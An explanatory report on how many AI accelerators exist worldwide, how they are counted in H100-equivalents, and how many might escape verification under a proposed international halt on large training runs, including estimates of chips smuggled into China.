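# Untracked AI accelerators and the training capacity they could supply during a halt

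## What makes an AI chip untracked, and why a halt depends on it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that AI systems run on. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend series. Accelerators are expensive and only a few companies can make them, so several proposals for international control of AI focus on them. If governments agreed to stop training the most powerful models, inspectors would enforce the agreement largely by monitoring chips, and any chips they could not find might be used to train models in secret. No such agreement is in force and there is no worldwide record of who holds chips, so any figure for the number of these untracked chips is an estimate.

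### Accelerators and how to count them

GPUs were originally designed for drawing graphics. Researchers began using them to train neural networks around 2010 to 2012, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the start of the deep-learning era to that step. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters using data. Nearly all of that work is multiplication and addition, and an accelerator performs many of these operations in parallel.

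AI computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The size of a training run is its total FLOP, and the speed of a chip is its FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparisons, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice that on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Real training runs reach only part of the peak, a share known as utilisation. At half its 8-bit peak, one H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and would need 32 years to complete 10^24 FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that total to train DeepSeek-V3, a model close to the state of the art in August 2025, so the same run would have taken a single H100 most of a century.

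Developers divide a training run among thousands of chips, which they connect with fast links because the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results. Equipment on this scale gives a government something to look for. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, as Sastry and colleagues point out, but thousands of accelerators fill a building, draw a great deal of power and come from a short list of suppliers.

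Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e) to measure training capacity. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiles statistics on AI, divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. ("Dense" excludes the higher speeds that vendors advertise for data containing many zeros.) One million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100e.

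Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.32 H100e, because Nvidia rates it at 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second and the H100 at 990 trillion. The ratio is the same for 8-bit integers. But the H100 also supports 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the A100 does not. If a developer trains in that format on H100s, an A100 has to do the equivalent work in 16 bits and is worth only about 0.16 H100e. A stock count would therefore list a thousand A100s as 320 H100e, though they might do the training work of only 160. H100e figures from different authors can also rest on different formats, and none of them accounts for memory or the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect training.

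### What a halt would restrict

In this report, a halt is an agreed and enforced stop to AI training above a stated amount of computation. The verifier is the government or international body that checks whether the parties obey it. The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that regards the development of superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) sets out a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The treaty would limit both training runs and collections of chips.

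| What the limit applies to | Size | Treatment under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free of approval and monitoring |
| Training run | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, then approval by US and Chinese inspectors |
| Training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Set of chips | Above 16 H100e | Registration within 120 days and housing in a monitored facility |

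Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner networks them to work on a task together. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are within the limit, but a third would exceed it.

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their 8-bit peak would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but they would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which a thousand H100s would reach in twelve days. Scher and colleagues judge that training at the banned scale would be impractical for small holders, and that few individuals would come under the rules by accident, since sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

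That arithmetic bears on whether a halt must track existing chips. Some plans leave them alone, and one argument for doing so is that production is growing fast enough to make them a minor share of the total. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A thousand H100s are a trivial fraction of world supply but could still cross the prohibited training threshold in under two weeks. The reply is correct, but it depends on the threshold being low. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the level of the leading models of 2025.

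If a halt sets a higher limit on training, breaking it takes far more hidden chips. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion article by a group of researchers in Mint, concedes that a single computer training a small model may be impossible to detect. But it argues that training a model well beyond current frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips running for months or years. An actor with a few thousand hidden H100s could break the MIRI limit within days and still be far behind the frontier.

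That gap narrows over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. A hidden stock of chips of constant size would therefore support more capable models every year unless the research behind that trend stopped too. This is why their draft also restricts research.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, divides a verifier's job into three checks. The verifier must confirm that declared work is what its operator claims, that known data centres are not also doing undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The first two checks concern rule-breaking on registered machines. Untracked chips fall under the third, which matters most where the parties distrust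 each other, since each will suspect the other of holding chips back.

Governments are nowhere near such an arrangement. American and Chinese officials discussed an emergency channel for serious AI incidents in September 2026, but it was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

### Three meanings of "untracked"

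The word "untracked" covers three situations, and a verifier would need a different remedy for each.

- A chip is **lost** when its maker sold it and the authority looking for it does not know where it is now. Better sales records and location checks would help.
- A chip is **undeclared** when its owner, and perhaps the owner's government, knows exactly where it is and has not told the verifier. Records kept by the party that is hiding the chip are of little use here, and the verifier has to fall back on inspections, informants and intelligence.
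- A chip is **exempt** when it is too old, too weak or part of too small a group for any rule to require a report. Only a lower threshold would bring it in, at the price of reaching further into the affairs of small companies and private persons.

The MIRI draft covers chips made on processes as old as the 28-nanometre generation of the early 2010s, so very few are exempt because of age alone. More are exempt because they are held in small groups. An owner could keep fifty A100s in one room without registering them, because together they fall just below the threshold of 16 H100e. The draft forbids owners from combining such sets into larger ones and asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales. Scher and colleagues do not expect many loose chips to remain unaccounted for once the clusters are registered, but they offer no count to support this.

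A single chip can fall under several of these headings, depending on who is trying to locate it. Suppose an H100 is installed in an eight-chip server, which passes through a distributor and a reseller in Southeast Asia and ends up in a data centre in Shenzhen, in breach of American export controls. Nvidia has a record of selling the chip to the server manufacturer. The American export office has at best a record of a declared destination where the chip no longer is, so for that office the chip is lost. The Chinese owner knows where the chip is and has physical access to it. The Chinese government may not know about the purchase, but it can make the owner report it.

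Suppose a halt comes into force. If the server is one of forty in the building, China has to register them all. Once it does, the verifier can track the chip, even though it reached China illegally. If the owner doesn't report the servers, perhaps for fear of admitting to contraband, the chip is undeclared. If the server stands alone, its eight H100e are below the threshold and nobody has to report it.

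A halt depends on what the verifier knows, so the untracked stock is the set of working accelerators whose holder or location the verifier cannot establish, even if others can. This includes exempt chips, because a verifier that receives no reports on them cannot locate them. A count of smuggled chips is therefore a poor substitute for a count of untracked ones. It includes chips that their holders might declare and omits chips that a government bought legally and could still conceal.

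### Who keeps records today

Manufacturers know most about where a chip is when they sell it, and much less afterwards. Tavenner (2026) explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that many chips reach their users through server makers, distributors and resellers, so the designer may have no dealings with the final buyer. Nvidia has a software tool, Fleet Intelligence, that helps establish where its hardware is running. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI) outside the United States, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It also plans physical checks after delivery. The tool covers a little over 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Buying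 Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. By comparison, Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone.

Cloud companies know which chips are in their own data centers. They own most of the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a full inventory of the chips either developer uses would have to come largely from them. These inventories are private, and chips have many owners. Besides the largest cloud companies, Epoch AI counts dozens of neoclouds, along with national laboratories, state-backed projects and ordinary companies that buy their own hardware.

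Export licensing offices see the transactions that need a licence. The US office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), also draws on trade data, intelligence, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and checks on foreign premises. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, said in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

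A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 will let the office see more. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists new licence requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions. The rule also requires a licence to ship chips anywhere in the world to data centres that offer more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. That amount equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is about 47 times the size at which the MIRI draft would require registration. If the office learned of Chinese customers' computing only through this provision, it could miss many clusters that a halt on MIRI's terms would have to cover.

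Outside estimators come closest to worldwide coverage, but they estimate totals and do not track individual chips. Epoch AI infers sales from company accounts, analysts' research and press reports, then divides the chips among owners. It estimates smuggled chips in China separately and does not try to locate each company's chips by country. Its figures also depend on when suppliers book their revenue, which can be when a server assembler takes delivery, weeks or months before the chips start running in a data centre. A verifier can use such estimates to judge roughly how many chips it ought to find, but not where to look for them.

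Together, these sources still fall short of a global chip registry, which would record who holds each accelerator and where, and be updated as chips are sold, moved or scrapped. Sastry and colleagues described an international registry in 2024 as one policy option among several, and *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), says regulators could add a centralised registry to location checks. In the US Congress, the Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and report suspected diversion, but these duties would exist only under US law. The act was still a bill in early December 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

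Without a registry, an estimate of the untracked stock has to start with all the accelerators that manufacturers have delivered and that still work. The next step is to find the gaps in the records: chips that smugglers diverted, that have aged or changed hands, that a government could withhold, or that even a working registry would miss. These chips would be scattered among many holders, so the estimate must then narrow to those that one actor could gather, power and connect. Only that portion can be converted into training capacity and compared with a limit such as 10^24 FLOP.

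## Counting the chips that exist

Estimating the share of AI chips that is untracked requires a world total, which nobody has counted directly. Manufacturers know how many accelerators they have sold but rarely publish the numbers. Most do publish their revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its AI Chip Sales database explains how to estimate chip sales from it. This method gives a total of about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold by the end of 2025.

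### From revenue to chips

Nvidia sells the most accelerators and publishes the most detailed accounts. Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division, which excludes gaming cards and chips for self-driving cars. It then subtracts revenue from networking, meaning the cables and switches that connect chips, to leave what Nvidia reports as compute. For the financial year that ended in January 2025, this reduces the total from $115.3 billion to $102.3 billion. A little of the remainder comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI counts 95 to 99% of it as hardware.

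The next step is to split the hardware revenue by chip model. Nvidia doesn't consistently report sales of each chip, but its executives' comments on earnings calls allow a rough split. The H100 and the H200, a version with more memory, brought in about 80% of the revenue in 2023 and 2024. The H20, a much weaker version designed for China under US export rules, brought in about 13% between February 2024 and April 2025. Epoch AI divides each model's revenue by its price, which it estimates from press reports and analysts' estimates. For the H100 and H200 in 2024, it uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000, with a middle value of about $28,200.

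The estimated number of chips depends on the assumed price. In round figures, if Nvidia earned $100 billion from hardware in a year and 80% of that came from H100s and H200s, dividing $80 billion by $28,200 per chip gives 2.8 million chips. The low price gives 3.2 million and the high price 2.5 million, so the price range alone creates a difference of 700,000 chips. The range is wide partly because Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, whose other parts raise the revenue per chip.

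Finally, Epoch AI converts each count into H100e. Its entry for the first quarter of 2022, for example, turns 147,645 A100s into 46,554 H100e.

A rare disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provides a check on the result. He reported that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, excluding China. His slide showed 6 million Blackwells because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwells.

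The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI had raised its assumed Hopper prices partly in response to Huang's figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the sales data records that a bug fix pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosure, and that a small increase in the assumed prices brought it back down. The Blackwell count is about 15% too low, and Epoch AI has not resolved that gap. The Blackwell gap is probably a better guide to the error to expect where no disclosure exists.

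### Chips from other designers

Google has so far kept its TPUs for its own data centres, so their number can't be estimated from sales to outside customers. Epoch AI instead divides Broadcom's revenue from TPUs by an estimated price. Broadcom handles the chips' physical design, orders production from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and sells the chips to Google. It earned about $20 billion from AI chips in 2025. Some 65% of that came from custom accelerators, and Google's part was probably around $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price by adding up the cost of a TPU's components and allowing for Broadcom's profit. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

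The mix of models matters even more for Google than for Nvidia. Twelve billion dollars would buy 2.9 million of the TPU v6e at about $4,100 each, or 1 million of the v7 at about $12,000. In January 2026 Epoch AI revised its assumptions about Broadcom's margins and how quickly Google moved from one generation to the next, which raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by 5% and of their computing power by 36%.

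For the remaining designers, the starting evidence varies.

| Designer | Starting evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Trainium) | Company statement that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed" by February 2026 | Unclear whether "landed" means delivered or running; newer Trainium3 chips left out |
| AMD (Instinct) | Company statement that Instinct revenue passed $5 billion in 2024 | AMD seldom separates these chips from its server processors |
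| Huawei (Ascend) | Outside analysts' estimates, which Epoch AI combines into about 800,000 chips for 2025 | The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000 |
| Cambricon (Siyuan) | Annual report listing 117,436 units sold in 2025, including small embedded chips | Uncertain speed, taken as 0.26 H100e per chip |

Estimates of a company's chips can be far off before the company comments, as Amazon's case shows. Epoch AI first estimated about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips from satellite images and statements about two large data-centre sites, then cut the figure to 1.4 million after Amazon's statement. A Trainium2 counts as about two-thirds of an H100, so the correction removed more than 700,000 H100e.

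Epoch AI leaves out several smaller programmes, including Meta's and Microsoft's own chips, Intel's Gaudi series and the products of start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks together they make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, though it describes its research on most of them as shallow. Ten per cent would be about 2 million H100e.

### The total and its range

More than half of the 20 million H100e were sold during 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page gives 90% confidence intervals for most of its entries, typically from the median divided by about 1.5 to the median multiplied by about 1.5. If the total were equally uncertain, it would lie between 13 and 30 million. The range is probably narrower, since errors in the estimates for different chips partly cancel and the largest component, Nvidia's, is also the best documented. But an error in an assumption that affects millions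 of chips at once, such as the average price of an H100, would not cancel.

The stock has grown a lot since then. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, updated in November 2026, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 came to about 4.5 million H100e, based on the figures in Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of the five largest designers. If growth continued at the same rate, the first three quarters of 2026 added some 22 million, and the total passed 40 million by the end of September. One later observation is consistent with this extrapolation. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs totaling 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, about 22% of the projected sales for that quarter, and Google's share in late 2025 was also about 22%.

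A verifier starting work at the end of 2026 would therefore face a stock perhaps twice as large as the one the detailed estimates cover. The figures on ownership and smuggling stop at the end of 2025, so the comparisons below use the total of 20 million for that date.

### Checking the count against components

Designers can't sell more accelerators than their suppliers can make parts for, so a count of chips can be checked against the supply of parts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its component estimates covers three inputs. Logic wafers are silicon discs that manufacturers cut into processors. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory, mostly by a TSMC process called CoWoS.

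For each chip model, Epoch AI works out how much of each input the estimated sales would have required. For wafers, the sum is:

wafers = chips ÷ (processors per wafer × share that pass testing × share that survive packaging)

If a wafer holds 60 processors, 70% of them work and 97% of those survive packaging, a million chips would take about 24,500 wafers. Epoch AI compares the requirement with the world's supply. It infers wafer supply from TSMC's revenue, packaging supply from analysts' reports and HBM supply from the memory makers' disclosures.

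The comparison has to allow for the lag between production and sale. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer is finished about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging begins and uses up the memory about eight weeks before the sale. It therefore assigns two-thirds of the packaging and memory for one quarter's sales to the previous quarter. TSMC's monthly packaging capacity rose from about 39,000 wafers to about 66,000 during 2025, so matching chips with capacity in the quarter they were sold would overstate the supply available to make them. Chips that had been made but not sold also have to be added to those sold. At the end of 2025 these included around 700,000 H200s in Nvidia's stock, according to a Reuters report that Epoch AI cites.

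On these assumptions, the chips of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value in 2025 and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity, but about 10% of its advanced wafers. A separate analysis by Epoch AI, which assumes 16 weeks for the wafers, puts the shares at over 90% for both memory and packaging and about 12% for wafers.

Packaging and memory limit the count much more tightly than wafers do, because phones and other products use most of the wafers. If all the remaining CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 had gone into more accelerators of the same kind, output would have been about 15% higher. The remaining memory would have allowed about 11% more. So the sales estimate for these four companies is unlikely to have missed a huge number of chips, unless the supply estimates are also wrong. They could be, because TSMC doesn't publish its packaging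 capacity, and analysts' figures for the end of 2025 range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month.

This check is not an independent count, because it takes its chip numbers from the same sales database and tests only whether enough parts existed to make them. It also largely excludes Chinese chips, since Epoch AI does not estimate their use of components.

Parts left over after counting the known chips can still point to a stockpile. In the last quarter of 2024, the four American designers' chips accounted for only 64% of the world's HBM, leaving about $2.65 billion of it for everyone else. Epoch AI connects this with reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before US export controls took effect at the end of December. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped around 7 million stacks to China in that month alone. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so this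 would have been enough for up to 1.75 million of them. Such a stockpile would not show up in chip revenue until the chips had been built and sold.

### Sold, delivered, installed and working

A chip counts as sold once its supplier books the revenue. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership notes that this can happen before the chip is delivered to the company that will use it, and installation comes later still.

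Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how many chips had been sold but were not yet running. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year it said installation took weeks. If the delay between sale and operation was one quarter, about 16 million of the 20 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025, compared with only about 12 million if it was two quarters.

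| Stage | What it includes | Estimate for the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Made but unsold | Finished chips in the supplier's stock | About 700,000 Nvidia H200s, plus other stock |
| Sold | Chips for which the supplier has recorded revenue | About 20 million H100e |
| Installed | Chips running in a data centre | About 12 to 16 million H100e |
| Still working | Chips sold, less those that have failed or been scrapped | Somewhat below 20 million H100e |

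An inspector who counted only running machines would have found 4 to 8 million fewer H100e than estimated from sales data, even if nobody had hidden anything. The uncounted chips would be in transit, in warehouses or in unfinished buildings. They draw no power, so a search based on electricity use would also miss them.

Epoch AI does not subtract failed or retired chips from its totals, but it expects the effect to be small because most of the stock is new. Its Nvidia count begins in 2022 and its counts for other designers begin later, so they omit some older chips that still work.

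### Who owns them

The five largest American cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the world total. Most of Google's chips were its own TPUs.

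Chinese companies owned just over 5%. This figure covers chips bought through official channels, including Huawei's, but not smuggled chips or computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Using customs records and data on domestic production, Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China. This estimate counts chips by location rather than by owner and covers a different period, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure smuggling.

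The AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had about 3%. Roughly a fifth of the total, or some 4 million H100e, remains in a group that Epoch AI calls "Other", which includes neoclouds, laboratories and ordinary businesses. CoreWeave is probably the largest member, with 850 megawatts of data-centre capacity. State-backed projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of these projects too, so they overlap with the other categories.

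This group has the least complete records. Analysts study the big cloud companies' purchases closely because those companies are so important to Nvidia, but they give little attention to the hundreds of smaller buyers. Epoch AI also calculates "Other" by subtracting the chips of every owner it can name from the total, so errors in all the other estimates carry over into this one.

Lists of individual data centres cover only a small share of the chips that exist. The State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources*, which gathers published figures for named clusters as of October 2026, lists about 44,000 A100s in total. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold more than three times as many in February and March 2022 alone. The index is a selection of notable machines, not a full count, but it gives an idea of how few chips can be located from public sources.

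Owners grouped under "Other" in Epoch AI's data are not necessarily hiding their chips. The same index lists 2,176 Blackwell chips at the drug company Roche, 4,032 at the trading firm Jane Street and 23,536 Nvidia chips in JUPITER, a German supercomputer. All of these would fall under "Other", yet their owners or suppliers have announced them. Most of the group's remaining chips probably belong to businesses that would register them if the law required it.

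Knowing who owns a chip doesn't guarantee that it can be found, because the ownership figures don't give locations. They also don't identify who is using the chips. OpenAI, which rents nearly all its hardware, used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A verifier looking for banned training would have to know who uses the chips as well as who owns them.

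### An error larger than the smuggling estimate

Smuggled chips are already part of the world total, because Nvidia recorded revenue when it sold them to their first buyer. Smuggling changes who holds them and where. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which draws on indictments and investigative reporting, estimates that 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips reached China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

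The middle figure, 660,000 H100e, is about 3% of the world stock. That share implies a stock of 22 million H100e, slightly more than the total of 20 million. Rounding explains the difference, since any stock between about 19 and 26 million would give a share that rounds to 3%.

Two weeks before it published that estimate, Epoch AI found a mistake in its ownership data. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for those data, it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other" and so had counted them twice, which added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the total. The duplicate chips were 1.5 times the middle estimate for smuggled chips, and probably made up nearly a quarter of "Other". If the published ownership shares still included them, the five big companies' true share was closer to 75% than 71%.

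The mistake hardly affects the smuggled share, which is 3.1% of 21 million and 3.3% of 20 million. But it rules out counting missing chips by subtracting those with known owners from all chips sold, because that remainder had included a million H100e that did not exist. Epoch AI could correct the error because it had a separate sales total to compare with the ownership data, but it has no second figure for the chips that really are in "Other".

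Sales estimates based on revenue can reveal only very large omissions. If governments declared 5 million of the H100e sold by the end of 2025, the estimate would show that most of the stock was missing from the declarations. It could not reveal a thousand hidden H100s, which are 0.005% of the total but enough to break the MIRI draft's training limit. It would also miss accelerators that a state-owned manufacturer supplied to its own government without publishing accounts. Accounts cover only the sale to the first buyer, so tracing a chip further requires records of individual serial numbers.

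## Estimating smuggled and diverted chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and tightened the restrictions a year later. Chinese buyers have continued to obtain the chips through diversion, which means redirecting goods from their declared buyer or destination to another. Most diverted chips are then resold on a grey market, outside the manufacturer's authorised channels. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers there can advertise them.

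Court cases and customs records show some smuggled chips leaving other countries, and interviews with Chinese sellers show some on the market, but neither source gives a count. Epoch AI found public allegations covering about 282,000 H100e through the end of 2025. It estimates a total of 660,000, and most of the difference depends on assumptions about unreported smuggling.

### What the known cases establish

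In the largest prosecution, US prosecutors in March 2026 charged a co-founder of Supermicro, a Californian server maker, along with a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of the company's AI servers to China. The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not decide the case against the other two. Supermicro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three.

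Sun's admission confirms that the scheme existed, but not how many chips it involved. Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers the intermediary company ordered went there. Epoch AI converts the full $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, assuming half were B200s. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At the same rate, $510 million worth of servers would come to only 29,000 H100e.

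The second-largest case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the difference of 50,000 chips, or about 111,000 H100e, as possibly diverted.

Some gap between imported and installed chips is normal, because chips can wait months for installation. But according to Crypto News Navigator's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, most of Megaspeed's Blackwell chips had arrived more than six months before the report, and Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand of them in Megaspeed's data centres. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but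 declined to say whether the warehouses held enough chips to account for the gap.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026). The Justice Department then led a criminal investigation. The statement, issued on 17 November 2026, announced no charges against the company or its former chief executive, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. Six days later, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, so they need approval to receive US exports. Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia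 scandal* (2026).

Nvidia said in October 2025 that visits to Megaspeed had found no evidence of diversion, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The newspaper later claimed that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the "no sell" listing. Nvidia responded that it had the Commerce Department's permission to ship, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

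In November 2026 Bloomberg found records of Blackwell hardware at a data-centre project in Shanghai with links to Megaspeed's founder. One Chinese company had pledged a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, as loan collateral, and another had listed a GB200 server. Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted this hardware, according to Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia Pares Gains As Report Traces Shipment Of Restricted AI Blackwell Chips* (2026), and it is unclear whether the US government authorised the shipments. The records are good evidence that Blackwell chips reached China, but they cover far too few chips to account for Megaspeed's missing 50,000.

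In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that distributors in China had sold at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in three months, and that the B200 was the easiest to find. Its reporters examined company filings and dozens of sales contracts, and spoke to people with direct knowledge of the deals, according to PC Gamer's *Financial Times report suggests chip smugglers shifted an alleged $1 billion worth*. No court has tested these findings. Nvidia replied that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and the newspaper found no evidence that Nvidia was involved in or knew of the sales.

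The report's prices allow a rough check on the quantity. Sellers asked about $489,000 for a rack the size of a large suitcase. If each rack contained eight B200s, $1 billion would buy about 16,400 chips, or 41,000 H100e. Epoch AI assumes a mix of B200s and older chips, and estimates more chips (24,000) but almost the same computing power (44,000 H100e).

C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that traces illicit trade, found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also used trade data to identify 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the universities' average price of $30,000 a chip, the shipments would have contained about 440 chips. Together,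 the two findings cover roughly a thousandth of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mention by name and considers its figures well below the true volume, so its work is better evidence of the smuggling routes than of the scale.

Prosecutors and journalists have continued to find new cases. The US Department of Justice counts seventeen defendants in six investigations who face or have faced US charges under the current administration. The table below adds several smaller or more recent cases from Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* and *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*.

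| Case | Allegation or finding | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global (US) | Diversion of 1,776 H100s | Plea deal, under which the chips are believed to have reached China |
| Three men in Singapore | Fraud involving servers worth $390 million | Charges in February 2025; final destination of the servers unknown at the time |
| Greg Lui (US) | Smuggling of servers worth over $300 million in 2023 and 2024 | Arrest and first court appearance in October 2026 |
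| Nine people in Taiwan | Illegal export of B300s, a newer Blackwell chip | Indictment in September 2026 |
| Sharetronic (China) | Invoices for about 300 servers worth $92 million | Origin of the servers unclear |

In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* reported that the investigations had implicated an Nvidia employee. This weakens the company's general denial but does not show that management knew. Smugglers also deceived some hardware inspectors, so a passed inspection does not prove that the chips stayed in place.

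### From known cases to a total

The known cases are an incomplete sample, and Epoch AI estimates the rest in two ways. One starts with chips leaving legitimate supply chains (diversion), and the other starts with chips on sale in China (resale). Since nearly every smuggled chip goes through both steps, the two results should roughly agree. Both come from Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range.

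The diversion estimate scales up the known cases by the detection rate, which is the share of all diverted chips that investigators or journalists have found:

smuggled total = known cases × share that really reached China ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI lists twelve cases, and Supermicro and Megaspeed account for 89% of their computing power. Its middle value for the detection rate is 25%. Dividing the full 282,000 H100e by 25% gives 1.13 million, but the published median for the diversion side is 530,000 because Epoch AI discounts the allegations before scaling them up. It counts between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, then assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate.

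Using the midpoint of each range reduces the cases to about 190,000 H100e, and the accuracy discount reduces them further to about 150,000. At a detection rate of 25%, this gives a total of 600,000. This simple calculation approximates the simulation closely enough to show how the detection rate affects the total.

| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is correct | Total after the discounts |
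|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million H100e | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 1.1 million H100e | 600,000 H100e |
| 60% | 470,000 H100e | 250,000 H100e |
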